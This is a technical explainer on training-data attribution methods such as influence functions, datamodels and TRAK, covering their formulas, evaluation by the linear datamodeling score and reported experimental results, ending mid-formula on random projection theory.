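# Datamodels and TRAK: tracing a model's predictions to its training data

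## What it means to attribute a prediction to training data

Datamodels and TRAK are methods for estimating what a machine-learning model's prediction would have been if some examples had been left out of its training data. Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT introduced them in *Datamodels* (2022), by Ilyas, Park and colleagues, and *TRAK* (2023), by Park, Georgiev and colleagues. Both are data attribution methods, which score each training example by its effect on a chosen model output. People use these scores to debug a model's errors, find mislabeled or poisoned data, and decide which data to keep.

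A *learning algorithm* is the training procedure (architecture, optimizer, settings) that turns a dataset into a model. The *target example* is the input whose prediction someone wants to explain. The *counterfactual* is the output that training on a different set of examples would have produced. For a classifier, the output under study is often the *margin*, the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. If a network gives a photograph of a cat 6.1 for "cat" and 4.3 for "dog", the highest-scoring wrong class, the margin is 1.8. A negative margin means a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues preferred the margin to recording only whether each answer was right, because that discards the model's confidence and is poorly suited to a linear fit.

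An *attribution score* is a number given to one training example for one target example. Nearly all methods treat these scores as additive, so they estimate the effect of a group of training examples by summing their scores.

One can directly measure how training examples affect a prediction by removing them, retraining the model and comparing the predictions. But CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so measuring the effect of each one this way takes 50,000 training runs. In practice it takes many more, because two runs on identical data produce different models, and the difference between them can easily hide the effect of one image.

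### The influence function

The classic shortcut comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. Training minimizes a total loss, which has one term for each training example. Instead of deleting an example, imagine changing the weight of its term by a tiny amount and asking how the minimum moves. The answer is a derivative, and computing it requires no retraining:

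$$I(z_i, z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the training example, $z$ the target example, $L$ the loss on a single example and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The rightmost gradient describes how the loss on $z_i$ changes with the parameters. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse determines how far the parameters move when the weight on $z_i$ changes, taking into account the losses on the other examples. The leftmost gradient converts this movement into a change in the target's loss. Deleting one of $n$ examples changes its weight by $-1/n$, so the predicted change in the target's loss is $-I/n$.

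The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training reaches that point. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large parameters meets both conditions. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression that recognizes handwritten digits. They took a misclassified digit, picked the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model without each image in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

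Deep networks break the assumptions behind influence functions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often erroneous in deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced the mismatch between the estimates and actual retraining to five sources, three of which account for most of it. First, a network has many minima, and retraining from random parameters may end in a different one, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the existing solution. (When Koh and Liang checked a convolutional network, they restarted training from its existing parameters, avoiding this problem.) Second, practitioners add a damping term to make $H$ invertible, and this term holds the parameters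 near their old values. Third, training usually stops short of the minimum, so the retrained model also reflects the effect of training for longer.

The remaining two sources are ordinary approximation errors, which come from treating a curved response as a straight line and from solving a large linear system inexactly. For most networks, Bae and colleagues found these errors to be at least ten times smaller. They concluded that the influence function is a good estimate of a different quantity, the effect of removing an example while keeping the network's predictions close to what they were. This quantity is useful for finding mislabeled examples, but it poorly predicts the result of a full retraining, which is what datamodels and TRAK aim to estimate.

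### A new model on average, or this particular model

Even a perfect method faces a limit if training is random. Networks start from random parameters and see the data in random order, and the differences this makes between models trained on the same data are *training noise*. No fact about the dataset can explain them. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ of the output $f$ as a sum:

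$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

A better attribution method can shrink the first term, the gap between the prediction and the average output over many training runs, but the second term, training noise, is the same for every method.

Datamodels and TRAK therefore estimate how a newly trained model would behave, on average over training noise, if the learning algorithm ran on different data. Datamodels fit a regression to the outputs of many retrained models, and TRAK averages its estimates over several retrained models. The averaging matters because, as *f-INE* (2025) reports, scores from TRAK, influence functions and a related gradient method, TracIn, vary considerably when only the order of the data changes.

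How one particular model would have behaved on different training data is a separate question from how the learning algorithm behaves on average. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a batch of old records made its current model reject an applicant. An average over models the bank never trained can't answer that, but it is exactly what the bank needs to decide whether to use the same records in next year's model. Ilyas and Engstrom make the single-model question answerable by fixing the initial parameters and the data order, so that the output depends only on the data and the noise term is zero. This question is the harder of the two, because averaging exact answers for every random seed recovers the learning algorithm's behavior, but the average does not reveal what any single model would have done.

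Training data can also affect predictions in ways that their average doesn't show. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that the dataset determines. In a small regression task, the researchers found a training point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but sharply increased the spread between runs. They found similar examples among handwritten digits and confirmed them by retraining. Datamodels and TRAK would rank such examples low because their scores track only the mean. The paper also derives the influence function without assuming convexity, as a limit of differentiating through every step of a long training run, which helps explain why influence functions work in deep networks as often as they do.

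Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, 2026) point out that an influence score depends on the behavior it measures, how the training example is changed (deleted or reweighted, for example), and the training process that follows. They varied these choices one at a time on a logistic regression that classifies pictures of clothing, a model simple enough that they could compute most of the influences exactly. They compared rankings of the training examples using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

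| Choice compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Loss on the target, or margin | 0.747 |
| Loss on the target, or raw score of the correct class | 0.408 |
| Deleting an example, or giving it slightly more weight | 0.980 |
| Deleting an example, or giving it much more weight | 0.771 |
| One further training step, or the influence function's re-optimization | 0.043 |

Approximation error cannot explain the first four rows, and the value in the last row is far too low for such error to be the main cause. A small convolutional network gave a similar result for the choice of behavior (0.944 for the margin and 0.501 for the raw score). The effect also appears in practical work. Li and colleagues used TracIn to search for wrong labels in CIFAR-10. When they measured loss, 54% of the examples in the top tenth of its list were mislabeled, compared with 83% when they measured the raw score of the correct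 class. For another estimator, the same switch made the results worse. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree without either being inaccurate, so one has to check first that they are estimating the same thing.

### The linear datamodeling score

Datamodels and TRAK aim to estimate a model's average output after retraining on a subset of the data, and the usual test of their accuracy follows from that. Park and colleagues proposed this test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), in place of the common practice of judging whether the highest-scoring examples seem relevant, because two images can look alike without one having much effect on the model's output on the other. An evaluator draws random subsets of the training set, retrains on each, and records the output on the target example. For each subset, the evaluator also adds up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS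 is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs. It is 1 if the sums put the subsets in the same order as the outputs do, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order reverses the other.

Suppose there are four training examples with scores 2, 1, −1 and 0.5, and the evaluator retrains on four subsets of two.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
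|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 2 |
| {2, 4} | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
| {3, 4} | −0.5 | −0.2 | 4 | 4 |

The scores put the best and worst subsets in the right places and swap the middle two. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

The LDS measures only whether a method ranks the subsets' outputs in the right order, so a method can have a high LDS and still be wrong about the size of every effect. Predicting 3 where retraining gives 2.6 doesn't lower the score if the order is right. The standard protocol draws 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set, then trains five models on each and averages their outputs. One evaluation therefore takes 500 training runs, and the final figure is the mean over 2,000 target examples. Some papers use a different test, so their LDS figures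 aren't directly comparable. Ilyas and Engstrom, for example, fix the random seed and in some tests remove only 1% of the data.

### Training noise in the score

Five models per subset are too few to average the training noise away. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out what the leftover noise does to the LDS. It biases the score towards zero, and drawing more subsets does not help. The size of the bias depends on a noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$: the variance of the output between retrainings on the same subset, divided by the variance of the average output from one subset to another. With $R$ retrainings per subset,

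$$\text{recorded correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

In three common test settings, the median estimated ratio over target examples was 3.43 for a small image network on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question), and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The gap probably arises because the image network starts from random parameters in every run, while the two language models start from a fixed pretrained state.

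On CIFAR-10, with a ratio of 3.43 and five retrainings per subset, the divisor is about 1.30, so a true correlation of 0.46 would be measured as about 0.35. On QNLI it would be measured as 0.45. Even a perfect method could score no more than about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. The divisor depends on the retrained models and not on the attribution method, so methods tested on the same models lose about the same proportion of their scores, and their ranking should mostly stay the same. Comparing scores between datasets is much less reliable, and so is treating a CIFAR-10 score as the share of the truth that a method captures. Strictly, the formula holds for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but the rank correlation shrinks in much the same way if the quantities are roughly normally distributed. Across 220 settings, the two kinds of correlation differed by at most about 0.02.

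Charles Spearman described a correction for this noise in 1904. The evaluator retrains at least twice on each subset, uses the disagreement between those runs to estimate the variance of the noise, and subtracts its contribution before computing the correlation. On CIFAR-10, two retrainings per subset with the correction left much less bias than averaging twenty without it. For comparison with older papers, Vary and colleagues can also use two retrainings to estimate the score that the standard five would have given. Across the three settings, this reached the same accuracy with between a fifth and a half as many training runs. If the same reduction applied to the standard protocol, it would need roughly 100 to 250 runs instead of 500.

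Ranking only a limited number of subsets introduces a further bias. The corrected score is $((M+1)\rho - 3\tau)/(M-2)$, where $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, $\tau$ is Kendall's tau and $M$ is the number of subsets. In the example above, five of the six pairs of subsets are in the right order, so $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and the corrected score is 1.0 instead of 0.8. The correction is right only on average, so the score for a single target example means little, but an evaluation averages over thousands of targets. On CIFAR-10, with TRAK as the method under test, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it, and just four came within about 3% of the result from all 300.

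The attribution scores are noisy too, because they depend on which trained models the method happened to use. Averaging over more models raises the LDS, and a similar formula predicts by how much. In most cases, Vary and colleagues could forecast the LDS of a large ensemble from two of its members, with an error below 0.01. They needed five members for TRAK computed from single models on CIFAR-10, which was noisier.

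## Datamodels: predicting an output from the list of training examples

A datamodel predicts a model's margin on one target example from nothing but the list of examples in its training set. It uses neither the contents of those examples nor the network's parameters. Ilyas and colleagues treat the whole of training as a black box and approximate it with a much simpler function, which they fit to the results of many training runs:

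1. Draw a random subset of the training set. Its size is a fixed share of the whole, the subsampling fraction.
2. Train a model from scratch on the subset.
3. Record the model's margin on the target example.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times, then fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the subset.

The regression's input is a vector with one entry for each training example, 1 if the subset contains it and 0 if not. For CIFAR-10 the vector has 50,000 entries. Writing $\mathbf{1}_{S_i}$ for the vector of subset $S_i$, $f(x; S_i)$ for the margin on target $x$ after training on that subset, and $m$ for the number of models, the fit solves

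$$\min_{w,\,w_0}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(w^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_i} + w_0 - f(x; S_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The weight on a training example is its attribution score. The predicted margin for a new subset is the sum of the weights of its examples plus the constant $w_0$. The predicted drop in margin from removing a group is the sum of the group's weights.

The last term makes this a LASSO regression. It penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets most weights to exactly zero, consistent with the expectation that a prediction depends on a small part of the training set. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 models predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than a fit to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty. Ilyas and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each target, using models held out of the fit.

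### One pool of models for every target

The random subsets don't depend on the target, so every target can share the same training runs. After each run, Ilyas and colleagues recorded the margins on all the test and training images and could then discard the model. They used one pool of runs to fit 10,000 datamodels for the CIFAR-10 test images and 50,000 for the training images. When the target is itself a training image, the regression leaves out the runs whose subsets contained it. Each additional target requires only one more regression, but standard LASSO software ran out of memory or never finished, so they had to write their own.

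The pool is the expensive part.

| Subsampling fraction | CIFAR-10 models trained | Accuracy of those models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 71.6% |
| 20% | 750,000 | 81.6% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 89.6% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 91.8% |

A model trained on 50% of the training set takes 17 seconds to train on one A100 GPU, so the 300,000 models take about 59 days on one GPU, or just over a week on eight. This is practical only because the network is small and the code is heavily optimized. If each model took a day to train, the same pool would need more than 800 years of computing. TRAK is appealing because it estimates similar scores from a few trained models.

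The subsampling fraction also affects which training examples a datamodel gives weight to. For example, a photograph of a plane against a blue sky might have many similar photographs in the training set. At 75%, every subset contains plenty of them and the margin hardly varies, so none of them gets much weight, even if together they matter a lot. At 10%, some subsets contain very few, the margin falls, and the regression spreads the effect over the whole group. A high fraction works better for an unusual image that depends on two or three near-duplicates, because little else changes between subsets and the effect of those few images is easier to detect.

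Ilyas and colleagues checked this intuition on simulated data, where each point had some of 150 yes-or-no features. Datamodels fitted at high fractions best predicted the effect of removing all the points with a rare feature, and those fitted at low fractions did best for common features. They have no theory for choosing the fraction. A low fraction also means that the datamodel describes less accurate models. In the table, models trained on 10% of the data are right 72% of the time, while a model trained on all the data is right 93% of the time.

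### How well the predictions hold up

To test the fits, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random subsets of half the training data, trained 100 models on each and averaged their margins. Pooled across all CIFAR-10 test images and new subsets, the predicted and averaged margins had a correlation above 0.99. This is less impressive than it looks, because some images are much easier than others and a predictor that used only each image's usual margin would probably do well too. The relationship also held across subsets for a single image, at least for the three images they plotted.

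A harder test computes the correlation separately for each target and compares predictions with single training runs. Ilyas and colleagues used it to compare datamodels with an earlier estimator by Feldman and Zhang. That estimator takes the share of models that classify the target correctly when their training subset includes a given example, and subtracts the share that do so when it doesn't.

| Method | Output it predicts | Models | Rank correlation |
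|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Right or wrong | 25,000 | 0.028 |
| Difference of averages | Right or wrong | 100,000 | 0.053 |
| Difference of averages | Margin | 100,000 | 0.213 |
| LASSO datamodel | Margin | 100,000 | 0.320 |

The largest gain came from measuring the margin instead of whether the model was right or wrong. With half-size subsets and an unlimited number of models, the difference of averages equals ordinary least squares up to a scale factor, so the last row mainly reflects the effect of the LASSO penalty. Training noise explains much of the remaining gap to 1. At the median noise ratio that Vary and colleagues found for a small CIFAR-10 network, even a perfect predictor would score only about 0.48 against single runs.

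In practice, people usually want to know what happens when particular images are removed, rather than a random half of the training set. For a sample of test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images from the full set and retrained up to 20 times. They chose the images in five ways: by the largest datamodel weights, by the most negative weights, and by closeness to the target according to influence functions, TracIn and the network's internal features. The predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a set of satellite images labeled by land use.

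This is stronger evidence than the result on random subsets, since the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee accuracy on nearly complete training sets with deliberately chosen images removed. With up to a fifth of the training set removed, the predictions were noisier but still correlated well with the outcomes. Removing images with zero weight had almost no effect, as predicted. The same datamodels predicted the effects of removals on a larger network, ResNet-18, somewhat less accurately.

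### Brittle predictions and leaked test images

With these predictions, it takes little compute to search for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make a model misclassify a given test image. In a linear datamodel, the best candidate set of any given size consists of the images with the largest weights. For 300 CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed candidate sets of increasing size, retrained, and estimated the size at which the average margin reached zero. They then increased that size by 20% to be safe and retrained. The average margin turned negative for 92% of the test images, compared with 67% without the extra 20%.

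Removing about 200 training images, or 0.4% of the training set, flipped about half of the test predictions when the images were chosen separately for each prediction. (The paper's introduction gives 200 and its body text 250.) For a fifth of the predictions, removing 40 images was enough, whereas the best competing method needed more than 600 to flip as many. These counts are upper bounds because the search may have missed smaller sets that also work. Mislabeling took fewer images than removal, as giving 35 chosen images the target's most likely wrong label was enough to flip half of the predictions. This is worrying for anyone who trains on data that strangers can edit, although an attacker would need a good estimate of the datamodel's weights to choose the images.

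Training images with large weights also tend to look like the target, so the weights can help find test images that have leaked into the training set. Ilyas and colleagues showed nine crowdworkers each CIFAR-10 test image beside ten training images chosen by weight, and asked which ones showed the same object. For about 10% of the test images, more than half of the workers picked the same training image. Some of the reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from test images that are almost the same as training images. FMoW images have map coordinates, so checking for leakage there required no human judgment. The datamodel weights found more of the test images taken close to a training image than a search by similarity of internal features did.

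### The weights as a description of the target

The 50,000 weights of a datamodel can also serve as a representation of its target image. Two images have similar representations if the same training examples help and hurt the model's predictions on them. The usual representation is the activity in a network's last hidden layer, whose individual numbers have no fixed meaning and change from one trained network to the next. Each datamodel weight belongs to a particular training example, so one can directly compare representations from different learning algorithms, as ModelDiff does.

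Datamodel representations also seem to contain more detail. About ten directions account for 90% of the variation in the hidden-layer representations of CIFAR-10 images, while the top 500 account for only half in the datamodel representations. Ilyas and colleagues found these directions with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of weights that vary most from image to image. The images at either end of a direction usually shared a visible feature, such as a pose or color scheme.

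People are good at seeing patterns in any row of pictures, so the researchers tested the groups by retraining. Each direction has an entry for every training image. They removed the training images with the largest positive entries, retrained, and measured the margins of the 100 test images furthest along the direction, the 100 furthest the opposite way, and the whole test set. Margins fell for the images at the positive end and rose for those at the negative end. Removing the training images with the most negative entries had the opposite effect. The average over the whole test set hardly changed in either case. The researchers show this for only three directions, drawn at random from the top 50, but the results are good evidence that the groups reflect how the models learn and not just what the pictures look like.

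### When individual effects add up

All of this assumes that the effects of individual training examples add up, and Ilyas and colleagues admitted that they had very little justification for it. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this assumption. It includes each training example in the subset independently with probability $p$, averages the output over training noise, and splits the result into a constant plus terms for each example, each pair, each triple and so on. This is a Fourier expansion for functions of yes-or-no inputs, and its terms are uncorrelated over random subsets.

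It follows that the best linear datamodel captures the constant and the single-example terms exactly. Its mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of everything else. The weight $\theta_i$ on an example, before any LASSO penalty, is the average change in the output from adding that example to a random subset. For a group $I$, the average effect of deleting it is

$$p\sum_{i \in I}\theta_i \;-\; \sum_{J} (-r)^{|J|}\, c_J, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

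Here $J$ runs over every set of two or more examples from the group, $|J|$ is the number of examples in that set, and $c_J$ is the coefficient for their interaction. The first sum adds up the individual effects, with a factor of $p$ because a random subset contains each example with probability $p$. The second sum adds up all the interactions within the group. Individual effects add up if these interactions are absent or cancel out. When $p$ is above one half, the multiplier on an interaction grows with the number of examples involved, so even small coefficients can matter.

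Saunshi and colleagues give an example where adding up individual effects fails badly. In it, a model gets a target right only if its training set contains more than half of a collection of related images, and random subsets usually contain well over half. Removing one image therefore almost never changes the answer, but removing enough of them does. The group's effect can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group.

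If the probability of a correct answer follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as more related images are included, its log-odds rise in a straight line and the images' individual effects add up exactly. The margin is closely related to the log-odds, which probably explains part of the large gain from switching to margins.

Saunshi and colleagues also found a way to measure, without fitting a datamodel, how good the best linear one could be. The method compares the outputs of models trained on overlapping subsets, and the number of models it needs doesn't grow with the size of the training set. For almost half of 1,000 test examples, interactions made up less than a tenth of the mean squared margin. The fit was worst for test examples with an average margin near zero, whose predictions are also the easiest to flip. This is partly because the mean squared margin includes the constant term, so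 a test example with a large average margin scores well whether or not the effects of individual training examples are additive.

### An output that no linear datamodel can predict

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, describe a tiny case where adding up individual effects gives no information at all. There are four training examples, and the output is 1 if the subset contains at least one of {1, 2} and at least one of {3, 4}. Otherwise it is 0. One can think of a question that requires two facts, each of which appears in two documents. Consider every subset of size two:

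| Subset | Output | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0 | 2/3 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 2/3 |
| {1, 4} | 1 | 2/3 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 2/3 |
| {2, 4} | 1 | 2/3 |
| {3, 4} | 0 | 2/3 |

The three subsets with example 1 have outputs 0, 1 and 1, and the three without it have outputs 1, 1 and 0. Both groups average 2/3, so example 1 has zero average effect, and by symmetry so do the others. The best linear fit therefore predicts 2/3 for all six subsets, no matter how many training runs are used to fit it. The LDS is undefined because equal predictions have no ranking.

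Changing the subsampling fraction doesn't correct the fit. Every subset of size three gives an output of 1, so the weights are again zero, even though removing examples 1 and 2 from the full set changes the output from 1 to 0. Real datasets contain many near-duplicates and repeated facts, so a weight near zero may mean only that other training examples have the same effect.

The obvious remedy is to add a term for each pair of examples, each triple and so on, but the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable. Heidari and colleagues restrict the form of the function instead. In one version, the predicted output is a sum of $R$ products, with one factor for each of $d$ groups of training examples:

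$$\hat v(z) = \sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}\big(\alpha_{rj} + \beta_{rj} z_j\big)$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if the training set includes group $j$. Multiplying out the products gives interactions of every order with only $2dR$ parameters. With 24 groups and $R = 4$, 192 parameters replace a table with one entry for each of the 16.8 million possible subsets. Another version, the tensor train, has two small matrices for each group, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent, and multiplies the matching matrices in a chain. For the four-example case above, 2-by-2 matrices are enough.

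Their main test trains small transformers to carry out three additions in a row. The training data for two of these steps comes from the optional groups, and each of the two can be learned from any one of three interchangeable groups. The first two columns of numbers give the squared error on unseen subsets, scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of 1. The last column gives the error in predicting what happens when all the groups that teach one step are removed together.

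| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| With pairwise terms | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.100 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.939 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.395 |

The tensor train cuts the linear datamodel's error by 89%. But Heidari and colleagues built this task to contain strong interactions, and the gains are smaller elsewhere. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on facts about sports and music, the share of variance explained on unseen subsets rose from 0.579 with a linear datamodel to 0.668 with a sum of products. Better prediction also didn't always lead to better choices of data. They used each method to choose the best three groups in ten versions of the addition task. The tensor train fitted to 1,024 subsets found a complete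 set in eight versions, no better than the linear datamodel, while kernel regression found one in all ten.

Scale is the larger obstacle. The experiments that retrained or fine-tuned models still needed compute for every training run, and they used at most 24 groups, whereas a CIFAR-10 datamodel covers 50,000 separate images.

### Imitating the training runs

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, make the opposite trade: they keep the assumption that effects add up and avoid the retraining. They start from one trained language model and leave its parameters alone. For each of many subsets of the training data, they learn a small correction to the model's output scores that imitates the effect of training on that subset:

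$$\tilde o_k(x) = o_x + B(h_x)\,a_k$$

The original scores for the next word are $o_x$, and $h_x$ is the activity in one of the model's layers. $B$ is a small network that all the subsets share, and the matrix $a_k$ belongs to subset $k$. Training adjusts $B$ and all the matrices together. The goal is for each correction to make the text in its own subset more likely without changing predictions on other text, and for the effects of the different corrections to add up.

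To explain a prediction, they apply each correction in turn and record how much the loss on the target changes. They then estimate a score for each training example using the same kind of LASSO regression as datamodels. In their largest setting, the regression has about 11.4 million unknowns, one per training example, but only 1,000 measurements, one per subset. It can work only if very few examples matter for any one prediction. According to the theory of compressed sensing, which studies such problems, recovering 50 influential examples takes about 617 measurements times an unspecified constant.

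On language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, Dagli and colleagues report that STRIDE had the highest LDS of any method they tested for pretraining data and ran more than 12 times as fast as the strongest alternatives. STRIDE is fast because it learns its corrections without using any retrained models, so the accuracy of its scores depends on how well those corrections imitate real retraining. Training also pushes the corrections to add up, so a good linear fit inside STRIDE is not evidence that the effects of real retraining add up. In a case like the four examples above, STRIDE would miss the same effects as a linear datamodel.

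## TRAK: estimating the same effects from a few trained models

Datamodels require many training runs because they treat each trained network as a black box. TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) also uses the network's gradients, so it needs far fewer. Since 1981, statisticians have had a good formula for the effect of leaving out one training example from a logistic regression. Park and colleagues approximate a deep network by a logistic regression and then apply that formula.

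### From a network to a set of scores

A logistic regression computes a score $f$ for the correct answer that is linear in its parameters, and training minimizes the loss $\log(1+e^{-f})$. A network that sorts images into many classes seems to have neither property. Park and colleagues get the right loss by choosing a suitable output to explain, the log-odds of the correct class:

$$f = \log\frac{p}{1-p} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log p = \log\big(1+e^{-f}\big)$$

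Here $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The left side of the second equation is the standard training loss for classification, and the right side is the loss of a logistic regression. A single regression therefore covers all the classes. Treating every pair of classes separately would take about a million regressions for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The log-odds equal the raw score of the correct class minus a smoothed maximum of the other scores, so they are close to the margin.

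The first step of TRAK makes this output linear in the parameters. It replaces the network with its tangent at the trained parameters $\theta^\star$:

$$f(z;\theta) \approx f(z;\theta^\star) + \nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)^\top(\theta - \theta^\star)$$

The result is a logistic regression whose input for each image is the gradient of the network's output on that image, instead of the pixels. Earlier work on the "neural tangent kernel" found that this approximation can be fairly accurate for networks with many more parameters than they need.

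These gradients are too long to use directly. A ResNet-9, the small image network in many CIFAR-10 experiments, can have 10 million parameters, so the leave-one-out formula would require inverting a matrix with 10 million rows and columns. In the second step, TRAK shortens each gradient to $k$ numbers, typically a few thousand, by multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix.

The third step applies the leave-one-out formula to the shortened gradients. For one trained model, the scores of all $n$ training examples for target $z$ are

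$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q$$

The vector $\phi(z)$ is the target's projected gradient. The $n$ rows of the matrix $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of the training examples. $Q$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry for training example $i$ is $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to that example's correct class. A training example gets a large score if its gradient points the same way as the target's and the model fits it poorly. The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions that many training gradients share, because if one of those examples were missing, the others would make up for it.

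Suppose $k$ is 1, the target's projected gradient is 3, and the three training examples have projected gradients of 2, 1 and −1. Then $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is 2² + 1² + (−1)² = 6.

| Training example | Projected gradient | 1 − p | Score | Score after thresholding at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 3 × 2/6 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 3 × 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | −1 | 0.4 | 3 × (−1)/6 × 0.4 = −0.20 | −0.05 |

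Example A has the largest gradient, but the model already gives its correct class a probability of 90%, so leaving it out changes little.

The 1981 formula also has a matrix of weights, and a denominator that corrects for how removing an example changes the curvature of the loss. Park and colleagues left both out because they made little difference in practice. The remaining formula is essentially an influence function for the linearized model. The curvature in this formula is never negative, so TRAK doesn't need the damping term that distorts ordinary influence functions.

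The fourth step averages over several models to reduce training noise. Park and colleagues train each model on its own random subset of the data, which they intended to handle duplicates and other redundant examples. They average $Q$ and the rest of the formula separately and then multiply the two averages, mainly for numerical stability.

Finally, TRAK moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount, the threshold, and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero, as in the last column of the table. It does this for the same reason that datamodels use a LASSO penalty. Park and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest LDS on the models they have already trained.

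### The 2023 evaluation

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or a two-class subset of it, ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, and BERT models fine-tuned on QNLI. On average, TRAK reached an LDS similar to that of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. Influence functions and TracIn were about as fast as TRAK but predicted the retrained models' outputs much less accurately.

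The CIFAR-10 scores depended on the settings:

| Models used | Projected length k | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models, stopped after 1 epoch | 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 100 models, stopped after 10 epochs | 1,000 | 0.265 |
| 100 models, trained for 25 epochs | 1,000 | 0.308 |
| 100 checkpoints from 5 training runs | 4,000 | 0.329 |
| 100 checkpoints from 10 training runs | 4,000 | 0.350 |
| 100 separately trained models | 4,000 | 0.355 |

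An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Five training runs gave almost as good a result as a hundred, so TRAK is practical for models that take days to train. These scores are well below 1, but training noise in the test probably limits even a perfect method to about 0.77.

TRAK was also good at finding brittle predictions, which flip when a small set of training images is removed. Its scores from 100 models were about as effective as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models. But the two methods' scores for individual training examples had a rank correlation of only 0.26, even among examples with nonzero datamodel weights. (The correlation with datamodels was 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn.) These results are compatible because finding a brittle prediction requires only the few most influential examples, and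 predicting the output of a model trained on a random half of the data depends on a sum in which many small errors can cancel. TRAK's ranking of the thousands of less influential examples is not very reliable.

### What the approximations lose

Park and colleagues justified the random projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, as does *Under the Influence* (2026). The lemma states that projecting a set of vectors onto enough random directions nearly preserves their inner products. However, the TRAK formula contains a matrix inverse, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that the lemma does not cover inverses. Two nearly identical matrices can have very different inverses if some of their eigenvalues are close to zero.

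Hu and colleagues proved that, without regularization, a projection can guarantee accurate scores only if it preserves every direction that the training gradients span. A large network usually has close to as many of these directions as training examples. CIFAR-10 would therefore need a projected length of about 50,000, compared with the 1,000 and 4,000 in the table above and the 20,480 that Vary and colleagues used in 2026.

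However, Hu and colleagues note that a longer projection does not always improve accuracy in practice. If a network has more parameters than training images and the images' gradients are linearly independent, the formula without projection gives every training image a score of zero for every other training image. A shorter projection avoids this and acts as regularization.

They also show that adding explicit regularization, a small constant $\lambda$ on the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it, greatly reduces the length needed. The length then depends on the *effective dimension*

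$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \lambda}$$

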